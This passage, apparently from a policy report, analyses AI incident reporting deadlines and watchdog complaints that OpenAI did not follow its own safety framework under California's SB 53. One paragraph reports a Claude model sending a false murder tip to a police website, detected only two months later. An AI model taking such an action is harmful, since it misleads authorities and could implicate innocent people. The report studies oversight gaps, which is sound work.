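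If the state laws had covered the breach, the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, counting from 12 August. Australia would have heard two to four weeks earlier. Illinois also lets a developer file a short report and amend it later, which would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting. But 54 of the 83 days had passed by 12 August. Because these deadlines start at discovery, only better monitoring can shorten the time before it.

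OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff didn't see it for almost 36 more hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. A reporting duty should therefore name an office that can act on reports immediately.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026 its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the company had taken about two months to detect and report it. The police had marked the tip as spam. Again, no AI reporting duty seems to have applied, because the tip caused no injury and fell far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, and one false tip would hardly have been material to investors.

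### The complaints against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made two complaints against OpenAI in 2026. A legal duty clearly applied in both, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The February complaint concerned safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI considered necessary only for models that can work independently for long periods.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point when it released the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

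The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if its reading of its framework was reasonable. In at least the Illinois version, the exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its framework could still face a penalty for not following it. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The second complaint should be easier to settle. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the published safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed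 the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI could argue that it promised to assign the tiers but not to publish them. An auditor with access to its files could quickly find out whether the tiers existed. California has no such auditor, so outsiders have to wait for OpenAI to release the tiers or for the Attorney General to request them.
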